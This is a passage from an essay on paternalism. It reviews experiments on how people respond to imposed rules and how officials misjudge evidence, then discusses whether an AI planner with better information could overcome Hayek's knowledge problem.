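This is closer to a benevolent override than either laboratory game, because the limit was sound and served the villagers' own interests. But inspections were rare, so villagers may have learned that the fine was a small risk worth taking, and may have treated the limit as permission to stop worrying about their neighbours. If every villager had expected an inspection, the limit would presumably have worked. Like the minimum of 5 points, the limit weakened people's goodwill without constraining them enough to make up for the loss. Overrides that remove the alternative, such as Sri Lanka's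 fertiliser ban, depend much less on goodwill.

### What people give up to keep a decision

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz tried to measure how much people will give up to decide for themselves.

The difficulty is that people usually want to decide because they expect a better result. Bartling and colleagues solved this in two stages. A participant first had the right to make a risky decision affecting herself and a partner. She could keep the right or hand it to her partner, and she stated the minimum effort her partner would have to commit to before she would hand it over. If she said 60, keeping the decision must have been about as attractive to her as handing it to somebody who would put in exactly 60.

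In the second stage, Bartling and colleagues offered the participant the same two sets of possible payments as plain lotteries, with no decision attached. If she cared only about the payments, she should have valued the lotteries equally. Suppose she valued the one from keeping the decision at 100 and the one from handing it over at 117. She had been indifferent between them when the first came with the right to decide, so that right was worth 17 to her. The average gap was about 17%, and it was larger when the stakes were higher.

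People might also hold on to a decision that affects somebody else because they like having power. Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel separated these motives in *Freedom, Power and Interference*, and found that people cared more about keeping others from interfering in their own outcomes than about having power over anyone. In *The Control Premium* (2014), David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler asked people to bet on either their own answer to a quiz question or a partner's. People gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to bet on themselves, even after accounting for how likely they thought each answer was to be right.

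These amounts are sizeable, but a planner who could greatly improve someone's health might be offering far more than 17%. The amounts also come from single decisions, and a person might happily hand over one decision, or ten, yet give up a great deal to avoid handing over all of them.

The best-known study of people who have handed over nearly all their choices is Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin's *The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged* (1976), conducted in a Connecticut nursing home. The home's administrator told the 47 residents of one floor that they were responsible for themselves and should decide how to arrange their rooms and spend their time. They could choose a plant to look after and which of two nights to watch a film. He told the 44 residents of another floor that the staff were responsible for keeping them happy. They also got plants, which the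 nurses watered, and a film on a night that the staff picked.

Three weeks later, nurses who didn't know the purpose of the study judged that 93% of the residents on the floor with more responsibility had improved, and that 71% of those on the other floor had got worse. When Rodin and Langer went back after eighteen months, 7 residents (15%) in the first group had died, compared with 13 (30%) in the second.

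A difference in deaths this large would be a surprising benefit from a short talk and a pot plant, and the evidence for it was weaker than Rodin and Langer first reported. In 1978 they published a correction to a mistake in their statistical test, and the corrected result missed the usual standard of significance. If three of the deaths had happened on the other floor, the two death rates would have been almost equal. The psychologist James Coyne and others have also criticised the design. Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors to each treatment, so anything else that differed between the floors, such as a good nurse or an outbreak of flu, could have produced the result. The talks differed in tone as well as in the choices they offered.

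Another nursing-home experiment suggests that control may not have been what helped the residents. Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit residents, and let some residents decide when the visits happened. Those residents did better than residents who had no visits, but so did residents who only knew in advance when the student would come. When Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on them after the visits ended, both groups had declined. Old people in institutions may benefit from having more to do and knowing what will happen next, which a considerate planner could give them without letting them decide anything. These studies can't confirm Mill's worry that judgement weakens without use, though he may be right.

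### Germans on enforced and voluntary measures

Researchers can use surveys to study rules that no ethics committee would let them impose in an experiment. In April 2022 Schmelz and Bowles asked 3,306 people, chosen to match the German population, about five ways of living with lower carbon emissions, and asked most of them about five Covid-19 measures as well. For each one, respondents rated how far they agreed with doing it themselves, from 0 (no agreement) to 4 (full agreement), in two cases, one where the government strongly recommended it and one where the government required it and checked that people complied.

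Most people were willing to do most of these things voluntarily. For instance, 63% chose 3 or 4 for heating their living room to no more than 21°C if it was only recommended, compared with 25% if it was compulsory. The share who didn't agree at all rose from 11% to 43%. Across all ten measures, the share who chose 0 or 1 under enforcement ranged from about a fifth for wearing masks to about three-fifths for eating less meat. Schmelz and Bowles call the average drop in agreement the "cost of control", and it was 52% larger for the climate measures than for the Covid-19 ones.

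They take this as evidence of control aversion, a negative response to being controlled, even when one would have done the same thing freely. The people who described themselves as most altruistic agreed most with the voluntary measures, and their agreement also fell furthest under enforcement. Schmelz and Bowles say this is because control can only crowd out good motives in people who have them. That may be true, but the scale would produce some of the same pattern on its own, because a person who chooses 0 for a voluntary measure can't go lower when it becomes compulsory, and a person who chooses 4 can't go higher.

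Enforcement bothered people much less if they thought the measure worked. Those who strongly believed in masks or travel limits agreed with these measures more when they were compulsory, probably because they wanted everyone else to comply too. People were also far less averse to enforcement if they didn't see the rule as restricting their freedom. Among the climate rules, the fewest people saw a limit on short flights as restrictive, perhaps because Germans can often take a train instead. People who trusted public institutions were also slightly less averse to enforcement.

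People disliked two of the climate measures, compulsory limits on meat and on room temperature, about as much whether or not they believed in the measures, trusted the government or worried about the climate. Schmelz and Bowles suggest that rules affecting a person's body or home feel like an invasion, whatever the arguments for them. They also tried to make the climate rules more appealing by describing them as a guarantee that free-riders would be punished or as an expression of shared moral values, but neither description made any real difference.

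These conditions are only correlated with resentment. A keen driver who hates the idea of banning cars from city centres may persuade himself that a ban wouldn't help the climate. If that happens often, a campaign to convince people that a measure works would reduce their resentment by less than the survey suggests.

Schmelz and Bowles don't conclude that governments should give up mandates. In their model of electric cars, a temporary ban on petrol cars in cities weakens people's green motives but also makes petrol cars less useful. If enough people switch, electric cars become cheaper and charging stations more common, and people keep buying them after the ban ends. But if the ban puts people off too much, they go back to petrol as soon as they can.

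### From pocket money to a planned village

Defying a rule costs little in a laboratory. The fine at Brown cost a defector 24 cents, and an agent who felt insulted could punish his principal and leave with more money himself. People who face prison or the loss of a ration card will more often obey, so the drop in cooperation probably overstates how much people would disobey a serious rule. It may also understate how much they would mind the rule, since losing one's home to a planned village is much worse than having a computer ignore one's vote. Bartling and colleagues' finding that people valued a decision more when the stakes were higher is consistent with this, although their high stakes were still small.

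The students had also volunteered. They knew that the experimenter would set the rules, that the session would last about an hour, and that they would be paid. A farmer whom officials move off his land has not agreed to any of it. Dal Bó and colleagues expect their result to apply to villages and workplaces, but say it is unclear whether it holds for whole countries, where one person's vote hardly ever decides the outcome.

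Relying on students seems to be a smaller problem, since the Colombian villagers and a broad sample of Germans both behaved much as crowding-out theory would predict. But the size of the effect varies so much, even between groups of students playing the same game, that no figure from these experiments is reliable enough to use in the formula for *c*, the harm that compulsion does even under a sound plan.

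The survey has the opposite strengths. Its rules are realistic, but its respondents only had to tick a box. In earlier rounds, willingness to take voluntary Covid-19 measures accurately predicted how many people later installed the tracing app and got vaccinated. That is some reason to trust the answers on voluntary measures, but not those on compulsory ones. Schmelz and Bowles deliberately asked how people felt about complying rather than whether they would comply. Someone who ticks 0 may still turn down his heating and forget about it within a month. But dislike of enforced Covid-19 measures stayed much the same over two years of surveys, so familiarity doesn't always reduce dislike.

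Germany has since tried something similar with a 2023 law that effectively banned new gas heating systems, though with exemptions and subsidies. Opponents named it the "heating hammer". Grist (2026) quotes the climate economist Gernot Wagner as saying that the government "basically fell" because of it. That overstates the law's role, because the coalition broke up over the budget, but the law did become a favourite target of the far right. Heat pumps are also expensive to install, so it is hard to tell how much of householders' anger was about the cost. Bowles told Grist that people don't feel controlled by a higher price, which would favour a tax over a ban. But his earlier review of experiments found that fines can weaken public spirit too.

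### Force, lost voice or an insult

These studies separately vary several things that the word "coercion" covers. The fine at Brown was equally compulsory whether the group or the computer chose it, so force can't explain why supporters cooperated less when the computer chose. Being distrusted can't explain it either, because the computer chose at random. The remaining explanations are that supporters lost their say, or lost the reassurance that a vote gives about what other people will do. A planner could avoid much of this loss by consulting people before enforcing the rule on everyone.

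In Kosfeld and Falk's experiment, the insult seems to have mattered most, because agents minded the same minimum less when no principal had chosen it. A planner could also reduce that harm by applying the rule to everybody and making clear that it implies no suspicion of anyone.

Of these studies, only the German survey asks about the same action with and without enforcement, so it comes closest to measuring the effect of force. But a government that makes something compulsory also shows that it doesn't trust people to do it voluntarily, and the question doesn't specify whether citizens would have had a say. The persistent dislike of rules about meat and heating, even among people who trusted public institutions, is probably the best sign that some people object to force itself.

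None of these experiments included a planner who knew better than the people he overruled and told them why. The computer at Brown had no expertise, and Kosfeld and Falk's principals were protecting their own earnings. The Colombian limit was well chosen, but participants were simply given it as a rule of the game. People may tolerate much more from an expert who is clearly right and on their side, or they may find such an expert more irritating than any other planner.

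## Experiments on how officials and experts judge for others

An expert who sincerely wants to help people can still misjudge what is good for them. Few historical cases test this cleanly, because Mao and Nyerere had power to lose and their officials had careers to protect. An experimenter can give an official all the facts he needs, make sure he gains nothing from any particular answer, and see whether he still gets it wrong. If his errors follow his political views, neither missing facts nor a hidden interest can explain them, which leaves ideology as the explanation.

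### The same numbers under two labels

In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) tested 2,878 staff of the World Bank and DfID, the department that then ran Britain's foreign aid. They adapted a test by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who had used gun control as the divisive topic.

Each person saw a small table of results. In one version, 223 patients who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of non-users, which is evidence against the cream, but someone who looked only at the 223 could conclude that it works. Most of the staff saw the same numbers in a table that compared places that had raised their minimum wage with places that hadn't, and showed in how many the incomes of the poorest 40% then rose or fell. Half of each group saw the column headings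 swapped, which reversed the correct answer.

| What the numbers showed | Right about skin cream | Right about minimum wage | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rash improved or incomes rose | 58% | 41% | 17 points |
| Rash worsened or incomes fell | 72% | 48% | 24 points |
| Both versions | 65% | 45% | 20 points |

On the minimum wage, the staff did worse than if they had tossed a coin.

The 20-point drop is weaker evidence of ideology than it looks. The minimum-wage question had a more complicated introduction, which may have confused people. Accuracy also fell by 17 points when the numbers showed that the minimum wage had helped the poor, a result most of these staff should have liked, since on average they leaned slightly towards more equal incomes.

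Comparing staff with different views gives better evidence. The strongest egalitarians were 6.3 percentage points less likely than people in the middle to read the table correctly when it showed that the minimum wage had hurt the poor. Those most in favor of income differences were 7.2 points less likely to read it correctly when it showed the opposite. These views had no detectable effect on how people read the skin-cream table. So ideology distorted how some staff read the numbers, but it probably accounts for only part of the drop.

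Staff with economics degrees were more accurate on both questions, but the change of topic lowered their accuracy about as much as everyone else's. Staff who worked on poverty were no more accurate than their colleagues.

The staff also made a large error that had nothing to do with politics. Banuri and colleagues asked them to choose between two treatments for a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. The first would save 4,000 for certain, and the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Only 22% chose the gamble. When the question instead said that 8,000 people would die under the first treatment, which is the same outcome, 65% chose the gamble. This difference is far larger than any effect of ideology in the survey, so planners can reason badly even when ideology plays no part.

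Dercon (2016), in *From Biased Bureaucrats to Mindful Mandarins*, cautioned that the results don't mean the organisations are biased. The staff answered alone and online, with no colleagues to check their work and no payment for correct answers. Some may have relied on their opinions because the sums weren't worth the trouble. A minister setting a real minimum wage would have more reason to do the sums, but also more reason to want a particular answer.

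### Elected politicians

Wording is less of a problem in *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) because the researchers changed only the labels. They tested 954 Danish city councillors, 39% of the country's total. Danish councils decide whether public or private suppliers provide many local services, and councillors disagree strongly about which to use.

In one experiment, councillors compared two fictitious schools. One had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones, and the other had 47 and 9, a higher share satisfied. In another, they compared road maintenance suppliers. When the suppliers were called A and B, about three-quarters of the councillors picked the better one, and their politics made no significant difference. When the suppliers were labelled "public" and "private", between 84% and 98% of the councillors whose views best matched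 the numbers were right, compared with 38% to 61% of those whose views conflicted most with them. The interaction between views and labels was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons and was in the same direction in the fourth.

These gaps are much larger than those among the aid staff, perhaps because politicians hold stronger views or because the topics differed. A councillor who has fought over private schools for years may care more about them than an aid official does about a minimum wage in an unnamed country. A sample of 1,006 ordinary Danes showed a similar bias about schools and no clear bias about roads. Their results didn't differ significantly from the politicians', so holding office had no clear effect on how well people read evidence.

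Baekgaard and colleagues expected more evidence to reduce the bias. In a third experiment, they gave councillors one, three or five lines of results about patients recovering from injuries, all favouring the same supplier. If anything, the extra lines increased the bias, though the increase was statistically significant only between one and five lines when the private supplier was better. Their estimates imply that, in that comparison, the share of correct answers rose from about 77% to 92% among the strongest supporters of private provision and fell from about 50% to 42% among the strongest supporters of public provision.

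The additional lines were no more convincing than the first, and they made the table harder to read. A single dramatic result might have been more convincing. Still, the experiment gives no reason to think that a longer report will persuade a planner who dislikes its conclusion.

### Good news and uncertainty

Planners also have to judge how much one new study should change their minds. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied this judgement in 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, mainly programme officers and mid-level government staff, and the rest were researchers or worked for aid agencies.

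Each person estimated how much a programme, such as cash payments to families whose children attend school, would raise enrolment. They spread their bets over a range of possible effects, which showed how sure they were. They then saw invented results, either better or worse than they had expected, and estimated again.

If someone expects a rise of 2 percentage points, sees a study that finds 4, and moves her estimate to 3, she has given the study a weight of 0.5. People gave good news about 0.17 more weight than bad news, as Bénabou's model of hopeful denial would predict. But many answers were erratic, and some people moved away from the new evidence or beyond it. Among those who moved part or all of the way towards it, the difference was between 0.05 and 0.08 and could have been chance.

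People also seemed to pay too little attention to how precise a study was, though this result was noisier and often not statistically significant. They did take some account of precision in another part of the survey, where they divided a real sum between cash payments, school meals and further research, knowing that the experimenters would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw less precise results for cash payments allocated 8.4 percentage points less of the money to cash payments.

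Vivalt and Coville simulated how these habits would add up. After six studies, a typical person would expect a rise of 4.5 points, while an unbiased reader would expect 4.1, and the typical person would be too sure of their estimate. In the simulation, the bias persisted even after nearly fifty studies because people misread each new study in the same way. The exact figures depend on noisy estimates.

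In Vivalt and Coville's survey, policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did before seeing any results. They were also more certain, despite knowing less about the programmes. But the two groups didn't differ significantly in how they responded to new evidence. Vivalt and Coville suggest that policymakers may have started out more hopeful because they had seen different evidence, in which case better information would help. The survey included only about 80 policymakers, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in bias.

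### Projecting one's own ideals

In all these tests, the planner had to work out what was true, but even a planner who gets that right must still decide what is good for somebody else. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, used 303 volunteers at a laboratory in Cologne to study how people make that decision. The volunteers weren't officials, but voters and junior officials often make this sort of decision.

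Each volunteer decided which of three payments a later participant could choose. In one version, the options were €15 in six months; €3 now and €10 in six months; or €5 now and €1 in six months. The volunteer could remove one or two options, advise against them without removing them, or write a message. Her pay didn't depend on what she did, so she had no financial reason to interfere.

Volunteers removed the least patient option 33% of the time, the middle one 12% and the most patient one 5%. About 38% never removed anything. When volunteers did restrict someone, they said in 65% of cases that this made the other person better off, so most of the interference was meant to help. In about a quarter of cases they said it made him worse off, which suggests that some were confused.

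Volunteers interfered just as much when every payment came at least a week later, so they seem to have disapproved of impatience in general. Behavioural economists usually justify such restrictions as protection against the temptation of immediate money, but if that had been the volunteers' motive, they should have interfered less when all the payments were delayed.

Ambuehl and colleagues then asked whether the volunteers were projecting their own mistakes or their own ideals onto others. The most patient volunteers imposed the most patience. If most volunteers had wanted to save others from their own weaknesses, such as spending money too soon, the least patient would have imposed the most. Instead, the volunteers acted as if their own preferences were right for everybody, which Ambuehl and colleagues call ideals-projective paternalism. The pattern also appeared in opinions about real policies,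 where lighter drinkers were more in favour of raising alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction.

Volunteers also overestimated how much others resembled them. Patient volunteers set stricter limits, but they expected to overrule people no more often than impatient volunteers expected to, because they thought other people would choose patiently too. Both groups were predicting the choices of the same people, so they can't all have been right. The strictest planners probably overruled more people than they realised.

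This doesn't show that the restrictions did harm, because taking €6 in total instead of €15 is a bad choice for almost anyone who isn't desperate for cash. But a volunteer couldn't tell who was desperate, and she couldn't infer it from her own patience.

### Three ways for a sincere planner to be wrong

Suppose a health ministry bans a fatty street food. It may have done so because nobody had measured how little harm the food does. It may have had good figures but misread them because its officials already believed that street food was dangerous. Or it may have known exactly how many months the food takes off people's lives, and banned it because the officials would give up the food to live those extra months, although the people who eat it would not.

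Better data on heart disease would supply the missing facts, but it might not correct the misreading, since officials would read the new data in the same way. It couldn't stop officials from replacing people's aims with their own, because that problem doesn't come from a mistake about heart disease.

Strictly speaking, the ideology diagnosis covers only mistaken beliefs about facts. The wishful planner in Li and Yang's model of the Great Leap was wrong about how much collective farms would produce, and a harvest could in principle have shown him his mistake. If a planner instead cared more about steel than the peasants did, that would be a difference in values, which no harvest could prove wrong.

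The line between the two isn't perfectly sharp. A planner who imposes his own tastes because he thinks everyone shares them has made a factual mistake, which a survey of what people want could correct. Persuading a planner who knows that people disagree with him and thinks they are mistaken would take a different sort of argument.

### What reduced the bias

Banuri and colleagues tested the effect of discussion at a staff retreat, where 81 DfID economists answered the minimum-wage question alone in the morning and in pairs after lunch. Accuracy rose by 12%. According to a World Bank brief, discussion also eliminated a sunk-cost bias, the tendency to continue a project because of money already spent on it. But discussion didn't reduce the effect of wording on the disease question.

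This evidence is modest. The economists had seen the same question that morning, and some may have worked it out since. A pair can also do better without either member becoming less biased, because only one of them has to find the answer and explain it. If 45% of people are right on their own, 70% of random pairs will include at least one person who is right. The disease question has no correct answer, which may be why discussion didn't help. If so, discussion should correct misread figures better than misplaced aims, and planners who share the same ideals might only become surer of them.

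Christensen and Moynihan found that having to justify an answer reduced bias among Danish voters, especially those most interested in politics, but that politicians resisted this effect. They suspect that politicians learn on the job to stick to their positions, because if strong opinions were the cause, the voters most interested in politics should have resisted too. Their experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation.

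Vivalt and Coville found that presentation also affects how people use evidence. People changed their estimates more when they saw extra detail about the spread of results. In a separate online experiment with 877 people, participants took better account of a study's precision when they saw its sample size instead of a confidence interval. Vivalt and Coville also report that other researchers have had some success with statistical training and decision aids.

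Telling planners what the other person wanted was the closest thing in these experiments to a remedy for substituting their own aims. In some rounds, Ambuehl and colleagues told volunteers that the participant described himself as impatient and either happy about it or full of regrets. Volunteers let the happy participants take €0.31 more straight away than the regretful ones, so they did care what people wanted. But on average they still limited the happy participants to about €3.45 of a possible €5.

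## Would far better information let an AI planner succeed?

An AI planner might know far more about each person than the volunteers in Cologne did, and have no tastes of its own to impose. Even if its motives were entirely good and it read evidence without bias, it could still fail because it didn't know enough, which was Hayek's objection to human planners.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this objection. AI can turn more of what local people know into data that others can use, and it lets one decision-maker handle more data at once. Either change makes central control more attractive.

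### A headquarters and two cafés

The model has two local managers and a headquarters, as in a small chain of cafés. Whoever owns the ovens and premises makes the decisions that no contract covers. Everyone also puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbours like to eat, and afterwards they bargain over the profit. A manager who owns her café could run it without headquarters, so she can bargain for a larger share of what her effort earns, which gives her more reason to make the effort.

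Joint control of both cafés multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by *λ*, the coordination gain, which is 1 if running them together gains nothing. The local autonomy term, *α*, is the value of her extra effort when she works alone divided by its value when she works with headquarters. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that each party gets the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the three could have joined the business. Let *v* be what a little more effort is worth when a manager works with headquarters and only her own café. Part of her reward is the same whoever owns the cafés. The rest is

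*λv*/6 if headquarters owns both cafés, or *v*/6 + *αv*/2 if each manager owns her own.

The first is larger when *λ* is greater than 1 + 3*α*. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so above this threshold everybody has more reason to invest under central ownership, and it produces more. Below the threshold, central ownership may still produce more if headquarters' own effort matters enough.

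Suppose *v* is £60, *α* is 0.2 and *λ* is 2. Since *λ* is above the threshold of 1.6, central ownership does better. Now suppose that only the manager can use what she knows. Even if headquarters owns both ovens, the second is useless to it without the second manager, so its bargain with the first manager no longer includes the coordination gain. Her reward under central ownership is halved, and local ownership does better however large *λ* is.

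| Manager's reward for extra effort | Her knowledge can be transferred | Her knowledge can't be transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters owns both cafés | £20 | £10 |
| Each manager owns her café | £16 | £16 |

In this model, Hayek is right only until a machine can copy local people's knowledge.

Headquarters must also be able to cope with what it learns. With *N* cafés, of which it can process only *K*, central ownership is sure to win when

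*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)].

With 100 cafés and *α* still at 0.2, *λ* has to be above 4.8 if headquarters can follow 25 cafés, and above about 1.2 if it can follow all 100. If *λ* is 2, headquarters has to be able to follow at least 61. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise *K*, because a model can take in hundreds of pages at once and look up more as needed.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s, software at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies set each store's schedule for mixing dough, baking and handing out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each one stocked. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of sales in the 1970s and now have over 40%. Most of this happened before modern AI, and chains can grow for other reasons, such as buying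 in bulk. When the AI company Anthropic let a language model run a small online shop in 2025, the shop didn't make a profit, although Brynjolfsson and Hitzig can imagine a later version doing much better.

*Economic institutions of artificial intelligence* disagrees with them, arguing that AI doesn't make central planning viable even inside a firm. This claim is hard to reconcile with how Walmart works. But Walmart plans using prices it doesn't set alone, and its customers can shop elsewhere. A planner who had replaced the market would have neither advantage.

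### What the model leaves out

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that some knowledge may never become data. People are still better at reading a face or a tone of voice, and at handling situations with few past examples. Predictions of what people want are less accurate when their tastes are unusual. A rover on Mars is too far away to wait for instructions from Earth. The law may require a human decision, or people may insist on one, as they might with a judge. Local control may also work better in turbulent periods, when fast reactions are valuable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these exceptions to shrink as AI improves.

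Their model also assumes that *λ* can't fall below 1, which means joint control never does harm. This rules out a headquarters that imposes the same bad plan on every café, though Tanzania's planners did something similar to villages. The model can show when central control would be worth having if the centre used its information well, but it can't show that the centre would do so.

The model is about production and investment. Nobody in it misjudges his own interests, and headquarters doesn't protect anyone from himself. Even if we apply it to private decisions, it gives little support for overriding them. Coordinating one man's choice of job with his neighbour's gains almost nothing, so *λ* is close to 1. He can get most of the benefit of a good choice without headquarters, so *α* is also close to 1. With both values near 1, the threshold is about 4. The result is more relevant to a fishery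 or an epidemic, where people's choices strongly affect each other.

### Knowledge that nobody recorded

*The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a 2026 statement from the AI company Thinking Machines, sides with Hayek, arguing that central planning failed because productive knowledge is tacit, local and fleeting, not because planners lacked intelligence. A chef or a shopkeeper is always learning from the day's results, so a database of what they know would soon be out of date. The company makes an exception for chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and easy to state and no relevant facts are hidden. It has a commercial interest in this view because it makes tools for adapting AI to each customer. DBx (2026), a blogger who quotes the statement, goes further, claiming that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can.

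Machines have already learned some skills that people can't put into words. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who popularized the idea of tacit knowledge, used driving as an example, and cars now drive themselves. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* accepts this but argues that driving was an easy case. It describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She reacts to his posture, his rhythm of speech and how he behaved last time, all at once, and couldn't list the clues. Any data about the meeting would leave something out, because somebody had to decide what to record.

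However, a planner may not need to understand the customer as she does. If a system had recordings of a million such meetings and data on which loans went bad, it might predict defaults better than she can. More capable systems should therefore weaken this objection a good deal for situations that come up often and whose outcomes eventually become known, but less for situations that have hardly ever occurred before.

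In a Project Syndicate commentary, Acemoglu relies on Hayek's remark that some knowledge cannot enter into statistics, and concludes that even an all-powerful language model couldn't deal with such knowledge. But Hayek's complaint was that statisticians lump unlike things together, and a system that keeps every separate record doesn't have to. Acemoglu's point about adapting to change is stronger. If a field flooded this morning and nobody has noticed, even the most intelligent planner can't discover the flood from last year's records. It needs a sensor in the field. Better AI makes observations more useful, but somebody still has to make them, and many people will object to observations of their homes, bodies and habits.

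### Wants that form in choosing

Even if a planner could observe everything, some of the relevant facts arguably don't exist yet. In *Big Data, Quantum Computing, and the Economic Calculation Debate*, Phelan and Wenzel (2023) concluded that a rational system couldn't replace the market even with no limit on the volume, speed or variety of data, because the market does more than gather scattered information.

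Cosmos Institute argues that no amount of data about what consumers said they wanted would have produced the Sony Walkman, because the product partly created the demand for it. Sony's surveys suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record. Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach, and he launched the Walkman in 1979 despite his colleagues' objections.

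This shows that surveys are a poor guide to new products, but Morita still guessed right by watching people. A machine that watched more people might guess right more often, but it could check its guess only by putting the product on sale and letting people refuse it. A planner could run such trials, but it would then be learning from people's choices rather than replacing them.

In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli gives a different reason why planning would stifle novelty. He sorts agents into three kinds. An active agent, such as a speed camera, responds to a set condition. A reactive agent, such as a chess program, finds its own way to a goal it was given. A proactive agent, such as an entrepreneur, sets new goals. Planning software is only reactive, because it proposes ways to use resources, predicts the results and ranks them against goals fixed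 in advance. Martinelli therefore thinks an economy without entrepreneurs would stop adapting, however good the software was.

Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* quotes a related argument from Stephen Phelan, who wrote in 2020 that a machine makes a poor entrepreneur because it doesn't care which outcome it gets, so people have to tell it what matters.

Both arguments depend on claims about what machines can't do. Martinelli admits in a footnote that artificial general intelligence might supply the missing initiative, but replies that it isn't foreseeable and probably isn't possible, so the argument relies heavily on a forecast about technology. A system might also invent and test thousands of products to serve a broad goal such as people's welfare, and it isn't obvious that it would have to want anything for itself to do so.

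Martinelli also sets planners a very high standard. In a town of a thousand people, the plan must give each person exactly the car he would have bought in a free market, or whatever he would have bought instead of a car. He says his argument is not a case against governments intervening in parts of the economy. An AI planner could fail his test completely and still be right to ban a dangerous drug.

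Buchanan's idea that people discover what they want by choosing raises a harder problem for overrides of personal choices. Suppose a planner assigns a young woman to either nursing or teaching. It correctly predicts that after ten years in either career, she would be equally glad to be in it. Even these perfect forecasts give the planner no basis for picking one, because each career would shape the tastes by which she later judged it. Her approval afterwards wouldn't prove much either, since people often come to accept what they can't change. More capable systems don't weaken this objection, but it applies mainly to careers, marriages and other choices that change people, and hardly at all to stopping someone from drinking from a poisoned well.

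### Other people and other machines

Some outcomes are hard to predict because they depend on how millions of people react to each other. In *The AI Calculation Debate*, Cass Sunstein argues that no AI in 2005 could have predicted that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation, and none in 2014 could have predicted Donald Trump's victories in 2016 and 2024. He attributes this to inadequate data rather than randomness, because there are unfathomably many factors and small social influences build on each other. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* reports that he applies the same reasoning to AI-driven planning. He has since told an audience at Harvard that AI can't predict revolutions either.

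How much better information would help an AI planner depends on what the planner has to predict. In Sri Lanka, local economists predicted the fall in the rice harvest almost exactly, without any AI. They could hardly have predicted when the protests would bring down the President. A planner with better data might predict the physical effects of a rule correctly and still misjudge how people would respond.

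Robson and Tosi (2025), in *AI and Political Economy*, think AI will make the economy less predictable. If other AI systems buy, sell and advise, the planner has to predict what they will do, which depends partly on their forecasts of one another. Robson and Tosi call this impossible, but companies have always had to guess what their rivals expect, and rough forecasts of prices and sales are still useful. A stronger objection is that progress in AI doesn't automatically help the planner. A system twice as good at forecasting gains little if everyone it is trying to forecast has one too. It would gain more if it were far ahead of the others or could read their data. Robson and Tosi grant that reading the data might work if nearly all citizens agreed to it.

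### Why tell the planner the truth?

People may also mislead a planner once they know it will act on what they say. Suppose a planner hands out hours of home help, and households that need 6 hours ask for 8. A good statistical system soon detects that people exaggerate by a third on average and cuts every request by a quarter. Most households then get the 6 hours they need, but an honest one that asked for 6 gets 4.5. Because the planner corrects for the average exaggeration without identifying who is honest, it gives honest households a reason to exaggerate, and next year this one will ask for 8 as well.

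Prendergast's yes-men wanted to please a boss, and Chinese officials wanted to protect their careers. Here everyone may love the planner and still exaggerate, because each household wants a little more help. A more intelligent planner wouldn't remove that motive. It could catch lies about things that leave a trace, such as a harvest, more easily than lies about pain or loneliness. The planner could charge for each hour of help, so that people would ask only for help worth the price to them. But then it would be relying on people's choices again, and poor households would ask for too little.

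Some people would withhold information altogether. *Digital Hermits*, by Miklós-Thal, Goldfarb and colleagues, models a firm that gets better at guessing private facts about its users from harmless ones. Sharing only the harmless facts is then no longer safe, so more new users share nothing and more share everything. A planner in the same position would know a great deal about some citizens and very little about others, and the two groups would probably want different things. The planner could demand the data by law, but that would mean more compulsion.

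Even accurate advice might damage the knowledge the planner relies on. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) describes a model in which people who work something out for themselves also add to the knowledge that everyone shares. Good AI advice gives them less reason to work things out, so shared knowledge shrinks and the advice that depends on it gets worse. In the model, this ends in collapse only if people cut their effort sharply once the AI has met their immediate needs, so it need not happen if they keep experimenting out of curiosity or pride.

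### Does the chooser still know best?

Most of this debate is about running an economy, but Mill was writing about individuals' own lives when he claimed that people know their own circumstances best. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, accepts that Mill and Hayek rested much of the case for free choice on this sort of knowledge. He proposes "Choice Engines", AI tools that the law might authorise or even require, to help people who lack information or neglect their own future. Such a tool might work out what a cheap fridge would cost a particular household in electricity over ten years. It would not override the household's choice, because the household could still buy the fridge.

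In Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a critic objects that Choice Engines are dangerous because they work. If the case for freedom to choose depends on the chooser knowing best, an AI that can identify her biases or predict what she will want next year better than she can removes that justification. Sunstein would keep the freedom anyway because he also values autonomy and dignity, but others might not. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2026) describes one camp that thinks people's mistakes justify bans and mandates, one that prefers warnings and automatic enrolment, and one that opposes paternalism altogether. Better predictions would strengthen the case for bans and mandates.

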